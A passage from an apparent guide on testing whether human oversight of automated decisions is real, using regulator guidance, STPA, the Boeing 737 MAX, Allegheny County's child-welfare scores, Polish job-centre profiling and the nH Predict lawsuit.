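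The ICO illustrates this with a tool that labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. She concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. The manager seems to have had information, authority and some training, but she did not give the red candidates enough attention.

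A green candidate in the same process may get a proper human decision. The law therefore applies to each decision about each person, and an employer can't use a careful review of the successful candidates to make up for a careless review of the rest. The employer also can't count the specialists who designed the scoring as human reviewers because, according to the ICO, they finish their work before any real candidate applies and so can't directly change what happens to one.

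These findings are good evidence of how the ICO reads the law but weaker evidence of how common the problem is. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical, and the ICO doesn't say how many failed the test. Its example of a recruiter who passes is also incomplete. She goes through every score, answer and CV and weighs them before deciding, but the ICO doesn't say how long she has or whether she ever disagrees with the tool. A manager could describe a recruiter's work the same way even if the recruiter only skimmed the applications.

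The requirement to review everyone can also conflict with catching the most errors. Suppose the benefits software assigned high confidence to 400 of its 600 flags, four of which were wrong, and the other 200 flags contained 26 errors. The reviewers work a combined 30 hours a day. If they spent all of those hours on the 200 less certain flags, they would have nine minutes for each instead of three and would probably catch more errors. But no human would have considered the other 400 claimants, four of whom would wrongly lose their payments.

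UK law seems to permit this arrangement if the office admits that the 400 decisions are automated, applies the safeguards, and has one of the special grounds for using any sensitive data. Under EU law, the office would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, most likely a law authorising the arrangement. Neither law allows the office to stop all 600 payments and tell every claimant that a person reviewed the decision.

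### The gap between design and proof

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively. A provider can demonstrate this before anyone uses the system by showing the override function, the on-screen explanations and the instructions. Whether people actually oversee it effectively depends on how the deployer uses it. Reviewers could oversee the same software effectively if they have the files and ten minutes per claim, but fail to if they have neither.

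Article 26(2) is closer to actual practice, but organisations tend to treat it as only a requirement to appoint someone. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart proves that the organisation named an overseer and might record their formal authority, but it can't show whether anyone has ever used that authority or what happened when they did.

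Organisations' own accounts of their oversight aren't much better as evidence. In a UK government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. The survey covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't directly contradict the recruitment findings. But most employers in the recruitment study also believed they had human involvement, and the regulator's evidence indicated that they didn't.

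The Dutch tax authority uses more than 100 tools to select taxpayers for closer attention. In 2025 the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, demanded information about them. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the regulator wrote that, judging by the answers, some of the tools had no human intervention or the tax authority didn't know whether they had any. For more than half of the tools, the justification for the selection criteria rested on general experience or was undocumented. The regulator asked for a plan to test all of the tools against the law.

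The letter did not rule that the tax authority had broken the law, and it acknowledges that a human need not always intervene beforehand, for example when the eventual decision has no significant effect on the taxpayer. An internal finance ministry note, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025), says that nobody could establish from the available information whether the tax authority complied with Article 22. Some of its staff may well have been reviewing the selections carefully, but the authority could not demonstrate it.

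The GDPR requires an organisation to demonstrate that it complies, so an office with careful reviewers but no records is also at legal risk. The logs that Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep will help only if they capture the right events. If a log records that a reviewer clicked "confirm" at 10:42, the office can prove that she was there. To show that she took part in the decision, the log would also need to record which documents she opened, for how long, and whether the payment continued when she rejected a flag.

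## Tracing what information reaches the overseer

An office can work out what its reviewers are able to know before it asks how careful they are. It begins with the failures they must prevent and follows the evidence of each one to the person who should act on it:

1. List the failures. "Software error" is too vague to trace, but "the office stops a payment over a form the claimant has already sent" will do.
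2. For each failure, write down the sign that would reveal it.
3. Find out where that sign is on record, if anywhere.
4. Write down who receives it, in what form and when.
5. Replay a past failure using only what the overseer's screen showed at the time.

A person who starts from the screen because it is easy to inspect will list what the software displays and find a use for each item, but will probably never think of the form in another department's files.

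### The controller's picture of the process

The first four steps are a simplified version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and other complex systems. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes such systems as sets of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which can be a person or a computer, takes control actions that change some process. The controller uses feedback to form a picture of what the process is doing, called a process model, and chooses its next action based on that picture. If the picture is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even though every part is working.

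In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in a crosswind in Moscow, touching down so softly that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The plane sped up instead and hit a highway embankment.

A full STPA starts with the losses to prevent, maps the control loops, and then identifies how each control action could be unsafe. This can happen in four ways: the controller doesn't take the action when it is needed, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. In the example office, a reviewer's main control action is to reject a flag. She can fail to reject a wrong flag, reject a correct one, or reject a wrong one after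 the payment has stopped. The last way doesn't apply to a single click, but it would apply to a manager who pauses the software and restarts it before anybody has fixed the fault.

The last step, where information matters most, is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. Leveson and Thomas work backwards from a controller's responsibility to what the controller must believe to carry it out, and then to the feedback that would make that belief accurate. For example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid. To detect a skid, it needs the wheel speeds and a reading from a unit that senses the plane's own motion. Similarly, a reviewer who must reject a flag when the claimant has sent the missing form needs some view of the incoming post to know whether the form has arrived.

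In an STPA diagram, commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing one can reveal a controller who gives commands without the feedback needed to choose them well, or feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it. Gaube and colleagues draw AI oversight similarly, and add that some overseers correct single outputs while others watch totals over days or weeks. The example office needs both, because a reviewer who sees 120 flags a day may not notice that flags for one kind of claim have doubled across the whole office.

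Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, in less time and for less money. They teach the method, so their claim should be discounted somewhat, and finding more scenarios doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents. STPA is also a deliberate worst-case analysis. It lists things that could go wrong without estimating how likely each one is, so an office with a long list must still decide what to fix first. But the method isn't specific to aircraft. An MIT technical report, *System Safety for Health Information Technology*, uses it to examine health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

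Here is a short version for the example office, with the details invented:

| Failure to prevent | Sign that would reveal it | Where it is on record | Who receives it, and in what form | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office stops a payment over a form the claimant has sent | The form | The scanning system | Post-room staff, as an image | The day after it arrives |
| The software attributes another person's wages to the claimant | A different date of birth on the wage record | The tax office's data | The reviewer, as the words "undeclared income" | With the flag |
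| The claimant missed a deadline because she was in hospital | Her explanation | Nowhere until she appeals | Appeals staff, in a letter | Weeks after the payment stops |
| A software update produces wrong flags for a whole group of claims | A jump in flags for that group | The software's logs | The manager, as one total for all claims | At the end of the month |

The reviewer does not get what she needs in time to use it for any of the four signs. A hurried auditor might miss this because all four have an entry under "who receives it".

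### Five tests for each sign

The first question about any sign is whether it exists, since sometimes nobody has built anything to produce it. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, though the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose that pilots feel when a plane stops, so they pressed longer and harder than necessary. An owner could have trained the pilots or bought stronger pedals, but the best remedy was to add the missing movement. In the example office, there is no record of the hospital patient's explanation until she appeals, but a phone call before the payment stops would create one.

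The sign must also reach the reviewer. The office has the missing form, but as an image that the reviewer can't open. The fourth column should name a person or a team, because an entry such as "The office has the form" would be true but wouldn't help the claimant.

Even if it arrives, it may come too late. The monthly total might eventually lead the manager to the faulty update, but by then reviewers could have confirmed hundreds of wrong flags. (Whether a reviewer has enough time to read what reaches her is a separate matter from whether it reaches her before the deadline.)

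The reviewer then has to be able to understand the information. "Undeclared income" could mean that the claimant hid a job or that the software matched the claimant to a stranger with the same name, and the reviewer can't tell which. A good way to check is to ask her what the screen would look like if the flag were wrong. If she can't say, or if it would look the same, the item on the screen can't help her catch that error.

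The fifth test is whether the sign comes from a source other than the system she is checking. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a controller's picture can go wrong: the feedback is incorrect, the controller misreads or ignores it, it doesn't come when needed, or it doesn't exist. Independence isn't on the list, but their braking example shows why it matters. A locked wheel has a speed of zero even while the plane is still sliding, so a computer with only the wheel speeds could register the plane as stopped, misled by a correct reading. The motion sensor helps because it doesn't depend on the wheels. If the reviewer sees an income figure that the software copied from its own mistaken match, she is checking the software against its own output.

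The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, turned a similar idea into questions for organisations in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It asks whether human assessors have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late when he had been at the dentist. But some other examples involve no extra information. An algorithm may treat an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud when a person would see at once that somebody had misplaced a comma. So an organisation shouldn't fail a reviewer on the fifth test merely because she and the software start from the same document, as long as she sees the document itself and not just the software's analysis of it.

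More data isn't always better, either. The Dutch draft warns that assessors can bring their own biases to additional facts, that privacy law limits what an organisation may collect, and that people may find it unpleasant to be asked for more information. The table helps because it ties each item to a particular failure, and an office has little reason to show assessors an item if it can't name the failure that item would reveal.

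### Replaying a failure

For the last step of the procedure, suppose the office later identifies all 30 wrong flags from one day. It retrieves exactly what each reviewer saw, removes anything people learned afterwards, and gives the cases to a colleague who doesn't know the outcomes. The office should mix in some correct flags from the same day, because anyone who knows that every case is a mistake will find signs of a mistake in all of them.

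Suppose the replay shows that six of the 30 wrong flags had a visible sign of the error on the reviewers' screens. For another 18, the sign was elsewhere in the office's records, mostly in the scanning system. For the last six, only the claimant had the information. The five reviewers therefore had grounds to reject only six of the 30, however carefully they worked. Connecting the scanning system to their screens would raise that number to as many as 24, but they would have to phone the claimants about the other six.

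The replay has to use the screen as it looked when the reviewer decided. If the office has since added a field that would have exposed the mistake, a replay on today's version will make the original reviewers look careless. This means saving what was displayed at the time, which few ordinary click logs would capture.

A replay can only use failures that somebody found. It leaves out people who wrongly lose a payment and never appeal, and accidents that haven't happened yet. The list of possible failures covers some of these cases, so using both methods is worthwhile.

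### What pilots and training evaluators did not know about MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful case because two groups of overseers lacked information about the same software. The pilots had to step in if the plane did something dangerous. Earlier, a group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had to decide how much training pilots needed to move from the previous 737 to the new one. Much of what follows comes from facts that Boeing admitted in a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021).

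The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and made its nose pitch up during a sharp, high-speed turn that is flown for certification but not on normal passenger flights. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal part of the tail. In June 2015, Boeing told the training evaluators that MCAS could activate only in that kind of turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound.

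Boeing then changed the design so that MCAS could activate from about Mach 0.2 when the plane registered a high angle of attack (a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS could now operate across nearly the plane's entire speed range, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft's airworthiness about the change, but not the training evaluators, who worked in a separate group with its own reporting lines.

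In August 2016 the evaluators provisionally chose "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish in a matter of hours on a tablet. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". When one of the evaluators asked him about the simulator flight, he didn't mention that MCAS now operated at low speed. Within days he proposed deleting MCAS from their draft report because it was outside normal flying conditions. He reminded them in January 2017, and they removed it. The final report appeared in July 2017, and neither the manuals nor the training materials for airline pilots mentioned MCAS.

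In the fourth column of the table, "the FAA" would have been an accurate entry for the design change, even though the evaluators were still working from a two-year-old briefing when they published. They were worse off on the fifth test, because they relied on Boeing's technical pilots to identify everything relevant to training, and those pilots knew that Boeing wanted nothing stricter than Level B. Stricter training could have meant sending every pilot to a multimillion-dollar simulator, which would have made the plane less attractive to airlines. One of the technical pilots had written in 2014 that "nothing" could jeopardise Level B. The evaluators also had sources outside this team. Their own airworthiness colleagues knew about the change, and a low-speed session in the simulator might have revealed it.

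Given what the evaluators knew in August 2016, Level B was a defensible choice, and another group with the same briefing might well have made it. A rule sending every flight control change to both FAA groups would have helped them more than a reminder to be thorough. It is harder to say what they would have decided with the right information, or whether more training would have prevented the crashes. The technical pilot's intentions are also in dispute, since a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. However, Boeing accepted for a second time in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) that it had deceived the evaluators.

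On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS, software the crew had never heard of, had activated during the flight. The crew could tell that the nose was going down, but nothing in their manuals or training connected this with MCAS. Other signs were missing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor, that Boeing had rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS, and that an alert for disagreement between the plane's sensors was not working properly on the MAX. That alert would have shown pilots when the sensor MCAS was using disagreed with another.

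*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes the two MAX crashes partly as overreliance on automation by pilots who had become distrustful of MCAS and hesitated to override it. This seems wrong for the Lion Air crew, who couldn't have relied on or distrusted MCAS because nobody had told them it existed. The usual remedy for overreliance is to tell people to be more sceptical, which would not have helped pilots who didn't know what to be sceptical of.

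The training evaluators learned of the wider speed range only after that crash. The MAX kept flying until March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed another 157 people. In its report, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames not only missing information but also faulty engineering assumptions, pressure to keep up production and weak oversight by the FAA. Some of those problems would have remained even if everybody had known exactly what MCAS could do.

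### When call workers could look past the score

Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were in a better position than the MAX pilots. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the score for a child's risk of ending up in care reaches 18, the case is a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

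The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding wrong values into the calculation, often by returning zeros from the database. Most of the scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score workers saw with the one they should have seen. It used 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those where the law or an open investigation had already determined the decision.

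The workers paid attention to the software. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they investigated more of the high-risk calls and fewer of the low-risk ones. They also departed from it when it was wrong. Among calls that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. These look like good decisions, because when social workers visited the families, they opened or offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the rest in that range.

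Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. For these, De-Arteaga and colleagues found such a clear difference only at the top of the scale, where workers investigated 66% of all calls that the software displayed as mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had that label. Workers may have followed the mistaken label this often partly because they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

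De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons the workers did as well as they did. The workers had heard the call, could open the county's records directly, had time to look, and had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. On this account, the information passed all five tests. The records were only partly independent of the score, because both came from much of the same data, but the error was in the score's calculation, so the workers could get around it by checking the records. If the records had been wrong, only the caller could have corrected them.

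This explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it because it did not compare workers who had the records with workers who didn't. The study also counts a score as "wrong" if it differed from what the software should have displayed, whether or not it was wrong about the child. Among calls that should have been marked for mandatory investigation, workers investigated about 71% however low the displayed score was, which De-Arteaga and colleagues take as evidence that the error did not mislead them. Before the software existed, workers investigated 58% of such calls. If they were simply ignoring a misleadingly low score, it is unclear why they investigated more of these families than before. Something else may have changed at the hotline, or the cases may have differed in ways the scores don't capture.

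Still, this evidence comes from trained people making real decisions about children, which is rare in this field. It is hard to reconcile with the view that people will follow a machine regardless of what else they know.

### More on the screen

The Allegheny screen displayed a score without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if workers had also seen the values behind the score, they might have spotted the zeros. But workers might instead have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records, and there is some evidence for this second possibility.

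In *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 clinicians written descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose a treatment. Some descriptions included a recommendation from a machine-learning system, and some of those recommendations came with an explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easy-to-follow explanation that gave them no way to find the mistake, the clinicians agreed with a panel of experts less often than when they decided alone.

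Explanations can still help. The colour-changing route in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues helped because the display looked different when the machine was wrong. But an explanation such as "this patient's symptoms suit this drug" or "undeclared income" can read just as well whether the machine is right or wrong. This is a particular worry when an AI agent summarises its own work for the person who has to approve it.

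Having good evidence on the screen is not enough either. In a 2023 experiment described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with an AI system's suggested rating of how suspicious it was. When the suggestion was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became significantly less accurate. They could see the mammogram itself, which did not come from the AI, and they knew how to read it. The five tests can establish that an overseer is able to find an error, but not that she will look for it. The EDPS suggests displaying how confident the AI is, which may direct attention to doubtful cases. But that figure comes from the system under review, so it offers little protection against errors made with high confidence.

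Another option is to show the machine's answer last, so that the person forms a view of the evidence first. The Dutch draft gives the example of a delivery company where an employee judges whether a customer's complaint is specific and serious, an algorithm separately looks at the customer's rating, and the decision comes only after both. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the effect of order on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first seems to make people more independent, which helps only if their own judgment is good enough.

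In the example office, the reviewer would know the software's answer even if its reasons were hidden until she had read the file, because she receives only flagged claims. To hide the answer, the office would have to mix in some claims that the software had not flagged. Adding 60 of these a day would cut the average time for each claim from three minutes to about two minutes and 44 seconds, but the reviewer could no longer assume that the software had found something wrong with every file she opened.

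## Testing whether the overseer can change the outcome

Suppose a reviewer in the example office opens a claimant's file, finds the form that the software treated as missing, and knows the flag is wrong. Whether the claimant keeps her money now depends on the authority the reviewer has in practice. That authority depends on five conditions, and a checker can test each one.

| Link | What must be true | Test | How it might break in the example office |
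|---|---|---|---|
| Written power | The rules let her reject the flag | Read the rules, including the exceptions | She may only add a comment |
| Working control | The software carries out the rejection | Reject a flag on a dummy claim; run a stop drill | The button doesn't work for older claims |
| Recognised permission | Colleagues treat the decision as hers | Interview reviewers and managers separately | Payments staff ring her manager before acting |
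| No penalty | Rejecting flags doesn't harm her at work | Compare appraisals and read the targets | Each override counts against her daily total |
| Lasting effect | The payment continues | Follow past overrides to the end | The software flags the claim again next month |

An override fails if any of the five links breaks. If each link holds nine times in ten and the breaks are independent, only about 59% of attempted overrides will succeed.

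### Written powers and working controls

An afternoon spent reading the rules is sometimes enough to show whether an overseer can change the outcome. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. However much its members knew, they could try to persuade the regulator but could not change grades themselves.

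A written power can also be narrower than it sounds. In its consultation draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks how assessors (its word for reviewers) can go against the algorithm, and whether they can disregard, complement or correct its data. If the software has attributed a stranger's wages to a claimant, rejecting the flag leaves the wages on the record, and the software may well flag the same claimant next month unless the reviewer can also correct the record.

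The office can test the control by inventing a claimant, getting the software to flag the claim, asking a reviewer to reject the flag, and checking whether the next payment goes out. The reviewer should do this on an ordinary working day and use her own login, because an administrator's account may have buttons that hers lacks.

### The stop drill

When a software update produces hundreds of wrong flags, rejecting them one by one doesn't fix the problem. Someone has to stop the software, and an office that has never tried to stop it can't know how long that takes.

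In a stop drill, a tester gives the manager on duty a report of an invented fault, such as a sudden run of flags against everyone who has moved house. The head of the office approves the drill beforehand, but the manager shouldn't know about it, because a manager who did would have the right phone number ready. The tester records when the manager decides to stop the software, when someone enters the command, and when the last payment instruction goes out.

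In the example office, 600 flags go through over a six-hour day, or 100 an hour. Suppose the manager takes ten minutes to decide, then spends 50 minutes finding the one engineer at the supplier who can halt the software. The payments system needs another hour to work through the instructions it has already received. In those two hours, 200 more flags go through. Normally about ten would be wrong, but if the faulty update has made half of them wrong, the delay exposes 100 people to a wrongful stop. An engineer who tested only the stop command might have reported that it works in a second and missed the two-hour delay.

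The manager might also refuse to stop anything without asking a superior. In that case the control may work, but the manager lacks permission to use it. The drill is also worth running when the usual manager is on holiday. The restart is worth including too, because people hesitate to stop a system they don't know how to start again.

Drills cause some harm. In the benefits office, a pause means paying a few people who aren't entitled to the money for slightly longer, which seems acceptable. In a hospital or a power station, a real halt could injure someone, so the tester should use a copy of the system or call off the drill just before the final command. The office should also be careful how it treats a manager who stopped the software over a fault invented for the drill, because she will wait longer next time if her superiors complain about the lost afternoon.

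### Following an override to the end

A record that a reviewer rejected a flag doesn't show whether the rejection changed the outcome. The follow-through test checks this by sampling past overrides and tracing what happened to the people concerned.

Suppose the office traces 40 overrides made three months ago. Four never reached the payments system, and managers later reversed five. In seven other cases, the software flagged the claim again and a different reviewer confirmed the new flag. So 24 of the 40 claimants, or 60%, kept their payments, although all 40 overrides would appear as successes in the log of reviewers' clicks.

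The three kinds of failure need different repairs: a better data connection, a conversation with the managers, and a way to correct the records that keep triggering the flag. The failures also discourage reviewers from rejecting flags. With the personal penalty of 0.2 used earlier, losing 40% of overrides raises the threshold for rejecting a flag from 60% to 67%.

A manager may be right to reverse a reviewer's decision, for example when the file shows that the reviewer misunderstood a rule. The tester therefore has to look at the reasons for reversals as well as their number. The tester also has to look at which decisions the manager re-examines. If she checks every override but no confirmations, she can find flags that reviewers wrongly rejected but not flags they wrongly confirmed.

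The test covers only the overrides that reviewers attempted, so a reviewer who stopped trying two years ago will not appear in the sample.

### Permission and penalties

To learn about the reviewers who gave up, somebody has to ask them, away from their managers and with a promise not to pass on names. Guidance from the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is a useful source of questions. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the final version that July, after a consultation. Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* summarises the guidance as saying that organisations should give assessors genuine authority to override decisions and monitor measures that include the override rate.

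Several questions in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' draft suit an interview about authority:

- Is it clear what the organisation expects of assessors?
- On what basis should they go against the algorithm?
- In which ways can they do so?
- Can they consider circumstances that the algorithm leaves out?

The regulator warns that the document is not a checklist, and a manager could answer all four questions satisfactorily without checking how reviewers work. The interviewer can learn more by asking a reviewer and her manager the same questions separately and comparing their answers. If the manager says that reviewers may reject any flag they doubt, but the reviewer says that she needs a document to prove a flag wrong, her colleagues don't recognise the permission that the rules give her.

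The interviewer should then ask about past events, such as when the reviewer last rejected a flag, whom she had to tell, and what they said. The interviewer should also ask whether she has ever confirmed a flag that she believed was wrong.

In one of the Dutch draft's examples, an intermediary decides claims for insurance companies and instructs its assessors not to favour the policyholder too often. Each assessor is free to approve any individual claim, but not all the claims that deserve approval. A checker who looked at one claim at a time would never notice this restriction.

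Penalties can be hard to see from outside. The EDPS observes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system turns out to have been right.

The most direct test is to compare the appraisals, pay and promotions of staff who override often with those of staff who rarely do. The comparison should be between people of similar accuracy, because a reviewer who rejects many flags might have a poor appraisal for rejecting the wrong ones. The example office has only five reviewers, far too few for statistics, so it would learn more by reading its own targets. If it expects 120 decisions a day and an override requires a ten-minute form, a reviewer who rejects six flags loses one of her six hours, and the target unintentionally penalises her.

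### Poland's job seekers

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer and the software gave each piece of data a score from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the third profile reduced people's chances of getting assistance, and single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in it.

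On paper, clerks had the authority to make the final decision. The Berlin research institute HIIG notes that the designers intended the software to advise them. Yet clerks changed the profile in well under 1% of cases.

In the government's own evaluation, cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to investigate why staff who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it. They point to ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, managers' role as intermediaries between the ministry and frontline staff, and working conditions.

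Any of these factors could discourage overrides even if nobody forbids them. If a computer system records overrides, a clerk who makes one stands out from those who accept every profile. If the policy is ambiguous, staff have to rely on their manager's interpretation. A clerk with people waiting has little time to justify a different profile. The study doesn't show how much each factor contributed, and it emphasizes that the reluctance depended on context.

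Logging overrides can deter reviewers from making them, but an office needs a log to run the follow-through test or to convince a court that its reviewers took part in decisions. The office can reduce this deterrent by recording confirmations in as much detail as overrides and asking reviewers to give reasons for a sample of both.

The low figure also leaves out part of what the clerks did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some worked around the system without openly correcting it. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), they explain that clerks asked open questions, which could draw long replies, and then had to choose from a set of standard answers. The ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire from the job seeker to prevent abuse. A clerk who chose a different standard answer could change the score before the software calculated the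 profile, and would then not need to override it. HIIG reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected, while for many others the computer made the decision.

So the override rate understates some clerks' influence over the outcome. But this influence was a poor substitute for authority, because it worked only while nobody noticed, depended on which clerk a person happened to see, and made the records look as if the staff agreed with the software.

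### nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict is mainly about penalties. This software estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, uses it to manage care for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans.

Reporters at the health news outlet STAT investigated naviHealth in 2023. Their summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* says that the company set an overall target to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees had to follow the predictions almost exactly or risk being fired. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents.

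For a patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. But an overall target allows some patients to stay longer if others leave sooner. If a manager applied the target to one employee with 50 such patients, the predicted stays would total 830 days and the margin would be about eight days. The employee could give two patients four extra days each, but would then have to offset any further extra days by shortening other patients' stays. Like the assessors in the Dutch insurance example, the employee could depart from the prediction for any patient but not for every patient who needed it.

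UnitedHealth has long called the nH Predict software a guide, and it gives its fullest reply in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). naviHealth's care coordinators, about 2,000 nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 physicians. Only the physicians can refuse coverage, and the company says they do so under Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set review dates for each stay.

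Most of the company's response concerns who issues a denial, but STAT describes pressure on employees who had the power to approve more days. Both accounts could be partly true. A physician might decide every denial while coordinators learned to refer patients to physicians as soon as the predicted days ran out. The company also rejects the allegation of pressure outright.

STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained records of at least one case in which a physician, a naviHealth medical director, cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. This is hard to reconcile with the company's account, though citing the prediction doesn't prove that it decided the case, and the patient's insurer was a different company, Security Health Plan.

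The statistics in the dispute are weaker evidence than they look. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), patients and their families cite a Senate staff report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), to show that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth and its software arrived together in 2019, so the rise could be due to the software's predictions, stricter human reviewers, or both. The often-quoted "90% error rate" is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and Potter notes that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients refused care, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 successes. The 9,980 who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases, or may have been too ill or tired to appeal.

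The lawsuit began in November 2023. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. His insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

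In March 2026 the court ordered something close to the appraisal test. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, so the plaintiffs can compare how the company treated its staff before and after. Because there are around 2,000 coordinators, the plaintiffs may also be able to compare those who often exceeded the predicted days with those who rarely did. The court refused to order the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee, and it postponed deciding whether the software was making coverage decisions.

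The case is far from a verdict. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), as of August 2026 neither side had questioned a witness under oath about the facts, and the court had not considered whether the case could proceed as a class action. On 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group again denied the paragraph alleging that it forbids employees to depart from the predictions and disciplines or dismisses those who do (*Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026). No court has ruled on that allegation, and a verdict might not settle it, because the surviving claims are about a contract.

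### Why a low override rate is not enough

Counting overrides is much easier than running any of these tests, but reviewers with full authority can also have a very low override rate. A figure like Poland's is therefore not conclusive, even though it looks damning.

Suppose the example office's reviewers reject only three of 600 flags a day, or 0.5%, and that all three are among the day's 30 wrong flags. This low rate doesn't establish that the reviewers are afraid to override. In the replay described earlier, only six of the 30 errors were visible on screen, so reviewers who caught every visible error and felt free to override would still have rejected only 1% of the flags. Missing information accounts for 24 of the 27 wrong flags that weren't rejected, and a lack of authority accounts for at most three. If the software made only three mistakes a day, reviewers who corrected all of them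 would also have a rejection rate of 0.5%.

A high override rate doesn't guarantee that overseers have authority either. The 40 overrides in the follow-through test would look good in a monthly report, even though 16 of the claimants still lost their payments.

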